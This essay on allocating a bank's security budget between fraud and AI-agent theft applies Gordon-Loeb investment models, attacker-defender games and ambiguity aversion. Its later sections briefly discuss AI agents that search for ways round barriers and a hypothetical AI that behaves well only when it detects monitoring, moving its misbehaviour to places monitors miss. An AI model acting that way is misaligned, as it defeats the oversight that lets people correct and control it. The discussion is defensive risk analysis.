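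When a defence reduces both losses, the bank should add the savings together. Suppose it has made the $7m and $1m split and then gets another $1m. Spending it on the current threat alone would save about $0.89m, and spending it on the emerging threat alone would save about $0.67m. Spending it on a stricter check on large payments that cut both remaining losses by 10% would save $1m. Gordon and Loeb left out investments that protect several things with related risks, but many of the best purchases against emerging threats are probably of this kind.

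### How far the 37% rule holds

Gordon and Loeb proved their rule for two families of functions and left open whether it held for every function that met their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. His counterexample starts from a threat that a company can remove completely by spending an amount m:

S = v(1 − z/m)^k, for z below m.

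If k is just above 2, the best spending can approach 50% of the expected loss. A small modification makes the function meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions without lowering that figure. If Gordon and Loeb had not required the second derivative of S to be continuous, k could approach 1 and the best spending could approach 100%. Spending can get this high when returns hardly fall at all. If $60m would eliminate a $64m expected loss and each dollar removed an equal part of it, every dollar would save about $1.07, so the bank should spend the whole $60m, or 94% of the loss.

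Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, showed that the rule holds whenever S is log-convex in spending, which means that each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability by no larger a percentage than the dollar before. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the best level of spending, z. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, a proportional cut of 1/R. Every earlier dollar cut the loss by at least that proportion, so the original expected loss vL must have been at least R × e^(z/R). Spending as a share of the original loss is then at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R), which never exceeds 1/e. Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, also extended the rule to a wide range of functions.

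Lelarge's condition is natural for a company that buys independent protections. If a firewall stops half of all attacks and a separate check stops half of the rest, a sensible company buys whichever is better value first. The condition is less natural when a defence can block a route of attack entirely or needs a minimum amount of money before it works. Kjell Hausken had found exceptions to the 37% ceiling before Willemson, partly by assuming that returns rise at first and fall later. Returns on a team that monitors AI agents might follow this pattern, since one analyst working office hours may catch very little.

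Fixed costs can also make the best amount jump. Suppose the bank has to pay $2m to set up its defence against the emerging threat, and only further spending reduces E. The emerging threat should then get nothing until E reaches about $7.1m, and $3m just above that, including the $2m set-up cost. A compromise of $1m or $2m would be wasted. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) studies a Japanese scheme with such steps, which will rate companies' security from three to five stars. In its simulations, large subsidies for reaching three stars can weaken the incentive to go on to four, leaving companies at the lowest level that satisfies the rules.

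People still present the rule as general despite these exceptions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to the cost of controlling AI agents, such as human review and automatic shut-offs, and describes an organisation that spends more than about a third of the expected harm as over-insuring. But the condition for the rule may well fail here, because taking away an agent's access to the payment system might remove one kind of loss completely, and human review has large set-up costs. Gordon and Loeb are more careful in recent work with Lei Zhou on AI-driven attacks, where they say that the best amount *generally* should not exceed 37%, according to the University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026).

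The original model also excludes catastrophes. Gordon and Loeb assume a company cares only about the expected loss, which they say becomes unrealistic when a loss is large enough. A risk-averse company should spend more than their formula gives.

### Losses that fall on others

The bank's figures cover only its own losses, but a breach can also hurt customers, suppliers and other banks. A company that ignores those losses spends too little from society's point of view, though the Council of Economic Advisers argued in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that this may be rational for the company. Underspending can persist in Lelarge's network model because each protected company makes the others safer, so part of the benefit goes to companies that paid nothing. As more companies invest, the incentive for the remaining ones falls in some versions of the model.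 In versions where it rises, every company may still end up waiting for the rest to invest first.

To correct for this, a decision-maker adds the outside losses to L and solves the same problem again. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, showed that this raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the expected outside loss. The increase can be much smaller. Suppose E is $4m and each threat costs other people three times what it costs the bank. Counting everyone's losses then raises the best total from $8m to $18m, and that $10m increase is about 5% of the $204m of outside losses.

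This correction changes the split only if the outside losses are proportionally larger for one threat than for the other. If both threats get the same multiplier and the bank has only $8m to spend, the best split is still $7m for the current threat and $1m for the emerging one. But if the bank refunds fraud victims in full, the current threat may cost other people very little, while a theft by AI agents could spread to other banks. Multiplying only the emerging threat's $4m by four gives $16m, and the best split becomes $5.7m and $2.3m. The bank has little financial reason to make that change, so a supervisor who wants it would have to require it or pay for it.

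### When a company's own AI creates the exposure

Gordon and Loeb treat vulnerability as something a company starts with. In a model published in April 2026, Choi points out that a company partly chooses its exposure when it decides how widely to use AI. An AI system with access to customer records and payments is useful, but an attacker who takes it over gets the same access.

In Choi's model, a company picks a level of AI deployment α and an amount of defence d. The AI has capability θ, and λ measures how damaging a breach is, given the company's existing controls. The probability of a breach through the AI is α / (α + d), and the damage is λαθ, so the expected loss is λα²θ / (α + d). Minimizing that loss plus the cost of defence gives

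d = α(√(λθ) − 1) if λθ is above 1, and d = 0 otherwise.

This rule has the same form as the bank's, with a square root and a threshold below which the first dollar of defence saves less than a dollar. A result of zero means the company spends nothing on the extra exposure from AI but keeps its ordinary security. A company below the threshold can still suffer a breach, because the threshold only shows whether defence is worth its cost.

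In the model, more capable AI increases both productivity and the damage from a breach, because Choi assumes that companies give more capable systems wider access before their controls are ready. If λ is above 1, better AI makes the company deploy less of it until θ reaches λ. Choi illustrates this with breach costs by industry, giving financial services a λ of 1.25 because their average breach costs about 25% more than the global average. With θ at 2, a financial services company would choose a deployment level of 1.84, compared with 4 if there were no cyber risk. If a breach cost outsiders as much as it cost the company, and a regulator could limit deployment but not set the company's defences, the best level would be 0.26.

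Choi uses these numbers as index values to show how the model behaves, not as estimates. No dataset records how much authority companies give AI systems as the systems become more capable, so nobody can yet check the central assumption. The paradox also disappears if a company gives even its most capable systems only the access each task requires. This is a practical option for the bank because limiting its own AI might reduce E, and the bank would lose more in productivity than it would spend on security. These limits would help against attacks that go through the bank's AI, but much less against criminals who use their own agents, which is the scenario the advisers used for E.

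### The missing input

All of these calculations depend on how much spending reduces the loss. For a current threat, the bank can often measure this. It could introduce a new fraud check in half its branches, compare their losses with those of the other half after six months, and use the result to set the value of a. An emerging threat has few or no losses to compare, so the bank could know E exactly and still not know how to divide its money.

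The bank example hides this problem by assuming that $1m halves either loss. Suppose $1m does halve the loss from the current threat, E is known to be $15.1m, and spending $y million on the emerging threat divides E by 1 + ay.

| The first $1m cuts E by | Best amount for the emerging threat | Remaining expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | $1.6m | $10.7m |
| 50% | $2.3m | $14.1m |
| 20% | $2.4m | $19.2m |
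| 9% | $1.5m | $21.7m |
| 5% or less | $0 | $22.3m |

The best amount to spend is small if the defence works very well, because a little money removes most of E, or if it works badly, because the money does more good elsewhere. The best amount is close to $2.4m if the first million cuts E by anything between 20% and 50%. A bank that is fairly sure the effect falls in that range can therefore choose a reasonable split without knowing the exact figure. But even a very large E doesn't justify buying a defence that might do almost nothing.

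*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), in which Gordon, Loeb and Zhou explain how a company could use the model, gives an example of the same effect. Their fictitious manufacturer has 20 sets of information and spends $1m at a time on protecting each set until the next million would save less than it costs. They assume that spending works better on more vulnerable sets. By their figures, a set with an expected loss of $80m gets $3m, while one with an expected loss of $20m gets $4m, because the first three million remove nearly all of the larger loss. The ranking depends entirely on how productive they assume the spending to be, and they acknowledge that there is "no absolute procedure" for finding this out. Willemson argues more generally that there is no reason to think any of the standard breach functions matches a real situation.

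The productivity of spending is especially hard to estimate for defences that work through other defences. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) notes that the Gordon-Loeb model suits independent technical controls but handles indirect effects poorly. A report on how criminals are using AI agents does not stop attacks by itself, but it might help the bank configure ten other controls, so its value depends on whether anybody acts on it.

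Tests can supply part of the answer. The bank could run an AI agent against a copy of its systems 100 times with a new control and 100 times without it, and count the thefts. If the agent succeeds 20 times without the control and 10 times with it, the bank can estimate that the control halves that agent's chance of success, with a wide margin of error. The bank would still have to assume that criminals use similar agents and methods and won't change them in response to the control.

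Even a good measurement may become outdated as attackers improve. If the bank's test shows that $1m halves the loss from this year's agents, the same $1m may reduce the loss from next year's by much less. The Gordon-Loeb model covers a single period, and later versions add the timing of investments or attacks that arrive in clusters. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats attackers' capability as growing, and separates protective effort that wears off from prevention built into a system's structure. Whether a given level of defence is enough then depends on how fast attackers improve, and the monograph calls estimating that rate its main open problem.

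## Allowing for attackers who respond to the defence

The calculations so far use last year's attack rate, whatever defences the bank buys. But criminals respond to those defences. If the bank tightens its checks on card payments, a gang that relied on card fraud can switch to cloned voices or AI agents. Last year's records then describe attacks on defences that the bank has since replaced.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) used an invented history of 2,111 attacks of two types to show that even a large record of attacks can be misleading.

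| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

A defender who sees only the first row, and can improve only one defence, will choose A. But B is about twice as easy for both groups, and looks hard only because the skilled attackers have mostly used A. If better defences against A pushed everyone to B, and the success rates held, successful attacks would rise from 615 to about 1,030. The example leaves out what each attack is worth. Perhaps the skilled attackers preferred A because it pays more, in which case pushing them to B could still reduce losses. The defender needs to know why attackers choose as they do, which can't be learned from success rates alone.

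### Chance and strategy

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared how best to divide a budget against chance events and against an opponent. They assumed that each dollar spent at a site removes a constant amount of damage. A defender facing chance events should concentrate on the sites where money has the highest impact, while a defender facing an opponent who picks the site should spread the money to lower the greatest remaining damage.

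Suppose a fire would cost the bank $56m at one branch and $42m at another, and is equally likely at each. Each million spent on protection prevents $4m of damage at the first branch or $5m at the second. If the bank has $8m to spend, it should spend it all on the second branch, where each million prevents more damage. But an arsonist who knew this would burn down the first branch and cause the full $56m of damage. If the bank instead spent $6m on the first branch and $2m on the second, a fire would cause $32m of damage whichever branch the arsonist chose.

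Applying this idea to the bank's two threats means redefining its figures. E has so far included a guess at the number of attacks, but the attackers now choose that number. Each figure will instead be the damage criminals would do in a year if they put all their effort into that one method, which is $64m for ordinary fraud and, say, $16m for theft by AI agents.

If chance decided between the two methods with equal odds, the square-root rule would give fraud $5.7m and AI theft $2.3m, leaving damage of $9.6m or $4.8m. Criminals who can choose will take the $9.6m. To make their best option as small as possible, the bank should move money towards fraud until the two amounts are equal:

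64 / (1 + x) = 16 / (9 − x).

This gives x = 7, so $7m goes to defending against fraud and $1m to defending against AI theft, and either method would do $8m of damage. If the last $1m also went to fraud defence, the criminals would switch to AI theft, which would be undefended, and take $16m.

Spreading in this sense means equalizing damage, not spending. The bank divides its money less evenly against a strategic attacker than against chance, and an even split of $4m each would let an attacker take $12.8m through fraud. Golany and colleagues point out that neither of their solutions matches the common practice of allocating money proportionally, which here would mean $6.4m and $1.6m.

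| Damage if criminals choose AI theft (E) | AI theft gets, against chance | AI theft gets, against a strategic attacker | Attacker's best result after the chance split | After the strategic split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4m | $1.0m | $0 | $8.0m | $7.1m |
| $16m | $2.3m | $1.0m | $9.6m | $8.0m |
| $36m | $3.3m | $2.6m | $11.2m | $10.0m |
| $64m | $4.0m | $4.0m | $12.8m | $12.8m |

Allowing for a strategic attacker reduces the budget for the emerging threat unless that threat is as large as the current one. If the threats arise by chance, the emerging threat gets some of the budget once E passes $0.79m. If criminals always pick the more damaging method, it gets nothing until E passes about $7.1m, because below that level they prefer fraud even when the bank spends all $8m on preventing it.

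This result depends on criminals being able to move freely between the two methods. Many people who commit card fraud probably can't run a team of AI agents, and a gang that is able to run one may have no interest in cards. The more the two groups differ, the closer the best division of effort is to the square-root split.

### Estimates that attackers can use

Brown and Cox criticised a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security used for terrorism, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. The bank's advisers used the same kind of multiplication to build E. Brown and Cox accept this approach for earthquakes and reactor failures, but argue that it fails when attackers can do their own research.

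An estimate of which attacks are likely can become wrong once attackers learn of it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which probably won't work. The third attack then becomes the most likely. An estimate can also become right because attackers learn of it, if an unsure attacker tries whatever the experts think is most likely to succeed. In that case, a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

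Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attack on port A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on port B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at each port. If the attacker can find out in advance whether the attack on B would work, and turns to A if it wouldn't, defending both ports is better than defending only B, even though B looks like the obvious target. Defending only B saves 540,000 lives on average (60% of 900,000). Defending both saves 576,000, because it also helps in the 12% of cases where the attacker moves to A and succeeds.

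If the attacker can't scout, defending only B saves 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 for splitting the defence. Splitting therefore has the higher expected value only if the chance of scouting exceeds about 63%. AI makes a chance that high more plausible for cyberattacks, since a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own lets attackers scout with little effort.

By Brown and Cox's numbers, the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72% when the attacker can scout both ports. They suggest that better-informed attackers may be less dangerous because such an attacker will call off the attack 28% of the time, but that doesn't follow, since every attack that goes ahead would now succeed.

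They recommend choosing the defence that does best under the worst credible probabilities, and spending on resilience, such as spare capacity and fast recovery, rather than on guesses about where the next attack will come. How far US agencies followed this advice is hard to tell. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* notes that little developed work exists on how the government approaches terrorism risk in practice.

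For the bank, the least reliable part of E is the number of serious attempts per year, because the attackers decide it. The amount a thief could take in one go is more reliable, since it depends mostly on the bank's own payment limits.

### Attackers who may not be strategic

Real attackers are often careless or badly informed, and a defender may not know whether it faces one of these or a strategic attacker. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, studied this problem using the $675m that the US government gave 47 urban areas for security in 2004. In their model, the attacker is strategic with some probability, in which case it hits the area with the greatest remaining expected damage. Otherwise it picks targets with fixed probabilities, whatever the defences.

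With defence assumed to be not very effective and an 80% chance that the attacker was strategic, the best plan gave New York $298m and Philadelphia only $0.5m. It left $20.9m of expected property damage at each of the top six areas and gave the other 41 nothing. The real grants were much more even. New York got $47m, and Fresno, with an expected loss of $0.2m, got $7m.

Shan and Zhuang then compared two mistakes: planning for a strategic attacker who turns out not to be one, and the reverse. In their main runs, planning for a strategic attacker was the less damaging mistake if the chance of a non-strategic one was at most 73%, and in most runs the limit was higher. When they varied the budget, the limit never fell below 58%, though they acknowledge that it can drop below 50% in extreme cases. They also assume that the attacker sees all the defences and values every target as the government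 does, which makes the strategic plan look better.

The bank's figures give a similar answer. If the attackers are strategic, the chance split costs the bank $9.6m instead of $8m. If they pick a method at random, the strategic split costs an average of $8m instead of $7.2m. The first mistake adds $1.6m and the second adds $0.8m, so the bank should plan for strategic attackers unless it is more than two-thirds sure that they aren't.

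### Making an attack not worth trying

Attackers can also respond by changing how hard they try. In *Balancing terrorism and natural disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) modelled a defender facing both, and found that extra defence can either increase or decrease an attacker's effort.

Ebel and Mitra's *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* shows how this happens by adding a profit-seeking attacker to Gordon and Loeb's model. In one example, if we take the paper's unit of money to be $1m, a breach costs the company $10m and earns the attacker the same. Each attempt costs the attacker $1m and, with no extra defence, has a 75% chance of success. The attacker then makes about 1.9 attempts. When the company spends $2.2m on defence, each attempt is much less likely to work, and the attacker compensates by making 3.7. The attacker gives up only when the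 company spends $6.9m, which Ebel and Mitra call the price of deterrence.

If the company followed Gordon and Loeb's formula, which doesn't account for the attackers' response, it would spend about $1.7m on defence. That is close to the level of spending at which attackers make the most attempts, and the company's total cost, including breaches, would be about $8.6m. Deterring attackers completely would cost $6.9m in total, because there would be no breaches.

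Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, apply the same approach to flaws in AI systems. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits itself first and the other sees this and responds. Here the defender commits to a rate m of finding flaws and a rate μ of repairing a system after a break-in. The attacker then chooses an effort a, which costs c per unit and finds flaws at the rate ra. If the attacker finds the flaw first, the break-in earns v per day until the repair, which takes 1/μ days on average. The attacker's expected profit is

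(v / μ) × ra / (ra + m) − ca.

The first unit of effort is the most productive. It earns about vr / (mμ) and costs c, so the attacker stays away when

m × μ ≥ vr / c.

Because the two rates multiply, the defender can reach the threshold by doubling both or by quadrupling one. AI can also move the threshold. If it doubles the rate at which attackers find flaws and halves the cost of their effort, the product of the defender's two rates must be four times as large to keep them away.

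Deterrence may be possible but not worth its price. In Majumdar and Chavan's illustration, an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past the existing defences. At one pair of prices, the defender's best plan is to buy both faster discovery and faster repair, and accept a 33% chance. At a different pair of prices, with attacks eight times cheaper than in the baseline, the best plan puts all the extra money into faster repair. The expected time under compromise is then 0.30 units, compared with 0.79 for a defender who could buy only faster discovery. They chose the numbers to show how the model behaves and did not fit them to real attacks.

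A deterred criminal may also attack another bank. Lelarge's companies spent too little because each one's protection also helped the others. But when protection mainly moves attacks to other companies, each company can have a reason to spend too much. A supervisor who adds up every bank's prevented losses will then overstate the country's gain.

### When attackers become more capable

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give almost the opposite advice about capable attackers. They distinguish detection (watching for an attack and reacting) from prevention (removing the ability to do damage, for example with a hard limit on the payments an AI agent can send). Detection pushes a strategic attacker towards routes that the monitors can't see. In one of their examples, more spending on detection raises the share of the attacker's effort spent on those routes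 from 14% to almost 100%, and the harm done through them from 0.15 to 0.40.

They then divide a budget B between the two. Above a certain level of attacker capability, all of the money should go to prevention. That level is

b × e^(2B) / (2 + δ),

where b is the ordinary loss that detection can reduce and δ measures how strongly detection diverts attackers. With b, B and δ all equal to 1, the threshold is about 2.5. If the attacker's capability is one and a half times that, moving half the budget from prevention to detection raises the total risk from 1.50 to 2.65.

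The threshold rises very quickly with the budget, from 2.5 when B is 1 to about 18 when B is 2, so the rule applies mainly to defenders with little money compared with their attackers. The units are also arbitrary, so a bank can't look up which side of the threshold it is on. And the model assumes that the routes that monitors miss are the same ones that lead to irreversible losses, which may not be true of a particular bank's systems.

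The two models give different results because they describe different losses. Majumdar and Chavan's defender loses money for as long as the attacker has access, so faster repair always helps. Nagaraj and Lee model a loss that happens in an instant, so repair comes too late. The bank faces both kinds of loss. Faster repair limits the damage from an intruder who is reading customer records, but it can't undo a $100m transfer that has already gone through. To guard against such a transfer, the bank could cap transfers or delay them by a day, which Nagaraj and Lee count as prevention because it changes what an attacker can do.

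Any defence the bank buys also becomes less effective as attackers adapt to it. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who aim their AI at the defences already in place. Attackers invest in evasion if the defender is good at detection, and flood the defender with alerts if it is good at sorting them. In the model, attackers lose the advantage of having many systems to attack if the defender can fully combine the signals from all of them. A bank whose fraud and network teams keep separate alerts might therefore gain more from combining those alerts than from buying another detector.

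### Even allocation in missile defence

Dividing effort evenly can work well when a defender doesn't know how hard each threat is to stop. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, modelled a commander who fires a fixed number of interceptors each round, sees which missiles are left, and fires again. Spreading the shots evenly over the surviving missiles requires no estimate of how hard each one is to hit, and it is the best possible policy if all of them are equally hard. If they aren't, and the number of interceptors grows at least in proportion to the number of missiles, the average number of extra rounds the even policy takes stays below a fixed limit, however large the attack.

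Dividing shots evenly can still be wrong. Suppose there are three rounds of three shots each, and three missiles that survive a single shot 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. The best opening is to fire two shots at the hardest missile, one at the next and none at the easiest. The policy also depends heavily on feedback. With only one round, its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of missiles grows. For ten missiles and an equal number of shots at each, the guarantee is only about 2.5% of the best achievable chance of stopping them all.

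This is weak support for giving the bank's two threats $4m each. The missiles don't change course in response to the defence, and the commander wants to stop all of them, whereas the bank's threats differ in how much damage they do. The bank also sets its budget once a year and may see no AI thefts in that time, so it is closer to the commander with one round. The result applies better to a security team that divides its hours among similar alerts and finds out within a day which ones it has dealt with.

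### Which AI threats are strategic

Nagaraj and Lee classify a cyber event by what triggers it. A faulty model update that reaches every customer at once is an accident, even if it does as much damage as an attack. An event is strategic if someone chooses its time and place after studying the defences. The same weakness can lead to both kinds of event. If many banks depend on one supplier's AI model, a faulty update or a deliberate attack could hit them all.

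Criminals who use AI to rob a particular bank are clearly strategic. Those who send the same phishing message to a million people are less strategic towards any single bank, because they hardly notice what it does. A bank's record of past phishing messages may therefore be a fair guide to next year's, provided criminals' tools don't change much.

Profit-seeking attackers also avoid some targets. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, attacking a shared supplier becomes worthwhile for a profit-seeking criminal once it serves 36 firms, but someone who mainly wants disruption would find it worthwhile once it serves five. Most recorded incidents come from people looking for profit, so a lack of past attacks on the supplier is little evidence of whether a hostile state would attack it.

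A misbehaving AI system falls somewhere between an accident and an attacker. No criminal directed the break-ins of July to September 2026, but an agent that meets one barrier may search for a way round it. The gaps that earlier agents used are therefore a poor guide to which gap the next one will use. Unlike the attacker in Golany and colleagues' model, however, an agent that is only trying to finish a task has no particular tendency to choose the most damaging route. The bank could reasonably treat the number of such episodes as a matter of chance, and assume that an agent which goes wrong will find the weakest control.

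An AI system that behaved well only where it detected monitoring would be much more like a strategic attacker. Adding monitors could then shift its misbehaviour to places they don't cover, as Nagaraj and Lee describe for criminals. Removing the system's access to large payments would help whether or not it behaved this way.

The bank may not have to settle the question before it spends. In *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009) let the defender invest in protection against disasters, protection against terrorists, or protection that works against both. For the bank, one example of the last kind would be a tested way of making payments without the AI supplier, which it would need after a bad update, an attack on the supplier or the shutdown of a misbehaving agent.

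## Dividing a budget when the probabilities are unknown

A backup payment system would help in several kinds of emergency, but the bank still has to divide most of its $8m between defences against fraud and AI theft. So far it has treated its doubtful numbers as measurements. Suppose the advisers reduce their range for E, the expected loss from AI theft, to its two ends, and think there is a 90% chance that E is $1m and a 10% chance that it is $64m. The mean is then $7.3m, and the square-root rule puts about $1.5m into defence against AI theft.

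But the 10% is a guess based on no actual cases. The bank's fraud figure is based on hundreds of cases a year, so a cautious board may feel that it should treat the two numbers differently. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether this is sensible, and have developed several formulas for doing it.

### Ellsberg's urn

The argument began with a thought experiment in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, by the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg (1961). An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player bets on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn and wins $100 if the bet is right.

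The player first chooses between betting on red and betting on black. Most people choose red, which has a one-in-three chance of winning, whereas the chance for black could be anything from zero to two in three. The player then chooses between a bet that wins on red or yellow and one that wins on black or yellow. Most people now choose black or yellow, because exactly 60 of the 90 balls win.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers red to black must think red more likely:

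P(red) > P(black).

Someone who prefers black or yellow to red or yellow must think that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Yellow appears on both sides of the second line, so it cancels and leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first. Ordinary dislike of risk can't explain the choices either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing, and anyone who relied on probabilities would take the bet more likely to win. Ellsberg pointed out that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately, and that their choices follow from a simple decision rule.

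For the bank, spending on fraud resembles the bet on red, and spending on AI theft resembles the bet on black.

### Two formulas for caution

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the best-known rule for such choices in 1989. The decision-maker lists every set of probabilities that seems credible, works out how each option would do under the least favourable set, and picks the option for which that result is best. For a bank that wants to keep its losses low, the worst-case rule is to choose the split x that minimizes

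max L(x, p), over all p in C,

where C is the collection of credible probabilities and L(x, p) is the expected loss from split x if p is right. In Ellsberg's urn, black has a worst-case chance of zero and red has one in three, so the rule favours red. Red or yellow has a worst-case chance of one in three, and black or yellow has two in three whatever the mixture, so the rule favours the usual choice there too.

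Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a less extreme rule in 2005, the smooth model. It keeps the decision-maker's weights on the different views but penalizes options that do very badly under some of them. The bank minimizes

q₁ × φ(L(x, p₁)) + q₂ × φ(L(x, p₂)) + …,

where q₁ is the weight on the first view and φ is a function that grows faster and faster as losses rise. If φ is a straight line, this is just the average expected loss. If φ squares each loss, a view that implies a $30m loss counts nine times as much as an equally likely view that implies $10m. The squaring applies to the expected loss under each view, so it represents dislike of not knowing which view is right. A board that also dislikes risk would need a second adjustment, inside L, for the sizes of the actual losses.

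Applying the rules to the bank, with its budget fixed at $8m, gives three quite different splits.

| Rule | AI theft gets | Expected loss if E is $1m | Expected loss if E is $64m | Average, with weights of 90% and 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | $1.5m | $9.0m | $33.9m | $11.5m |
| Smooth model, squared losses | $2.35m | $9.9m | $28.7m | $11.8m |
| Worst-case rule | $4.0m | $13.0m | $25.6m | $14.3m |

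The smooth split looks like a good bargain because it raises the average by about $0.35m but lowers the loss in the bad case by more than $5m. A bank that follows it acts as though the chance of the high figure were about 24% instead of 10%. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012) explain in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* that, in general, an ambiguity-averse decision-maker behaves like someone who maximizes expected utility with more pessimistic beliefs. The split is also easy to defend to a board that doubts its advisers, because it does better on average than the expected-value split if the true chance of the high figure is above about 16%.

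The advisers' 10% estimate would have to be much further off to justify the worst-case split, which beats the expected-value split on average only if the chance that E is $64m is above about 33%. If 10% is right, the worst-case split has an average loss of $14.3m, hardly better than the $14.4m the bank would expect to lose by ignoring AI theft. The rule also does not depend on how likely the bad case is, so the bank would spend $4m whether the chance of $64m were one in ten or one in a million. This gives a lot of influence to whoever suggests the highest figure. An adviser who persuaded the board that $100m was credible, without claiming that it was likely, would raise the budget for AI theft to $4.6m.

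Much of this comes from how the bank uses the rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula uses the worst credible probabilities, which don't have to make the worst outcome certain. The bank arrives at $4m because its credible set includes the view that E is definitely $64m. If the advisers agreed that the chance of $64m was between 5% and 20%, the worst-case rule would use 20% and put $2.2m into AI theft, slightly less than the smooth model. The rule works best when nobody can defend any weights, or when an opponent will seek out the worst case, which is why Brown and Cox recommended it against terrorists.

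The smooth model has a different weakness, which is that somebody has to choose φ. Raising losses to the fourth power instead of squaring them would put $3.3m into AI theft, and as φ becomes more curved, the amount approaches the worst-case rule's $4m. Facts about AI theft can't determine φ, because it describes how much the board dislikes not knowing the odds. One way to find φ is to ask the board what known expected loss it would accept in place of the uncertain one. A board that squares its losses would accept up to $13.1m at its preferred split, which is $1.3m more than the average. If that seems too much to pay for certainty about the odds, the board should use a straighter φ. Other methods, such as minimizing regret or info-gap analysis (which asks how wrong an estimate can be before a plan fails), don't use weights.

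### When ambiguity aversion favours less prevention

Alary and colleagues showed that a board's dislike of unknown odds (ambiguity aversion) can justify spending more or less on the emerging threat, depending on what the money buys. In their model, ambiguity aversion raises spending on self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, but can lower spending on self-protection, which makes a loss less likely.

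Suppose a firm has $100m and would lose $50m in a successful attack. The chance of an attack is either 5% or 15%, and the firm thinks these equally likely. If it were indifferent to ambiguity, it would act on the average of 10%, but it dislikes ambiguity and acts on 12%. A dollar is worth twice as much to the firm after the loss, when it has $50m left, as it is before.

Self-insurance pays off only after a loss, so it becomes more attractive as the loss seems more likely. Self-protection is different. The most the firm should pay to lower the chance of an attack by one percentage point is about

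0.01 × [u(100) − u(50)] / [p × u′(50) + (1 − p) × u′(100)],

where u is the firm's utility, u′ is the value of an extra dollar and p is the chance it acts on. The top of the fraction is the benefit, and p does not appear there, because one point off the chance is worth the same whether that chance starts at 5% or 15%. The bottom is the cost of giving up a dollar. This rises with p, since a firm that expects trouble is more reluctant to part with money it may soon need. The pessimistic firm therefore pays less for prevention.

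| Measure | Highest price if the firm acts on 10% | Highest price if it acts on 12% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cuts the loss by $1m if it happens | $182,000 | $214,000 |
| Lowers the chance by one percentage point | $630,000 | $619,000 |
| Removes a tenth of whatever the chance is | $630,000 | $743,000 |

Alary and colleagues established the direction of the effect, but in this example the drop in the second row is too small to matter much to a budget.

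The last row shows why *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection* (Snow, 2011) reached the opposite result. Snow assumed that prevention removes the same proportion of the risk whichever probability is right. Removing a tenth of the risk lowers a 15% chance by 1.5 percentage points but a 5% chance by only 0.5. The pessimistic firm therefore pays more for the measure, because it does the most good in the scenario that worries the firm most and narrows the gap between the two scenarios.

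*The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (Berger, 2014) instead changes the timing, so that the firm pays for prevention in one period and faces the possible loss in the next, as in most security budgets. The payment comes from money the firm is certain to have, so fear of a later loss no longer makes paying more painful. A measure that takes a fixed number of points off the risk keeps its value if the firm's aversion to ambiguity is constant, and gains value if that aversion weakens as the firm becomes better off. A proportional measure gains value in both cases. A clear reduction in prevention is hard to derive unless spending makes the odds even less certain, which Berger considers implausible.

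The bank example fits Snow's case because each million spent on AI theft removes the same share of E whether E is $1m or $64m. That is why the cautious rules moved money towards the emerging threat. The effect that drives Alary and colleagues' result does not arise when dividing a fixed budget. The bank will spend its $8m in any event, so reluctance to spend can affect the size of the budget but not its division. The division can depend on whether a defence does more good when the threat is large. A limit on transfers does, because it stops more thefts when there are more to stop. If a measure removed $0.5m of expected loss whatever the value of E, the board's dislike of ambiguity would be no reason to spend more on it.

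Eliminating a threat is a special case. Alary and colleagues found that an ambiguity-averse decision-maker will always pay more than an ambiguity-neutral one to eliminate a risk, because doing so also removes the doubt about the odds. If the bank takes its own AI agents off the payment system, it no longer needs to know how often one of them would have gone wrong.

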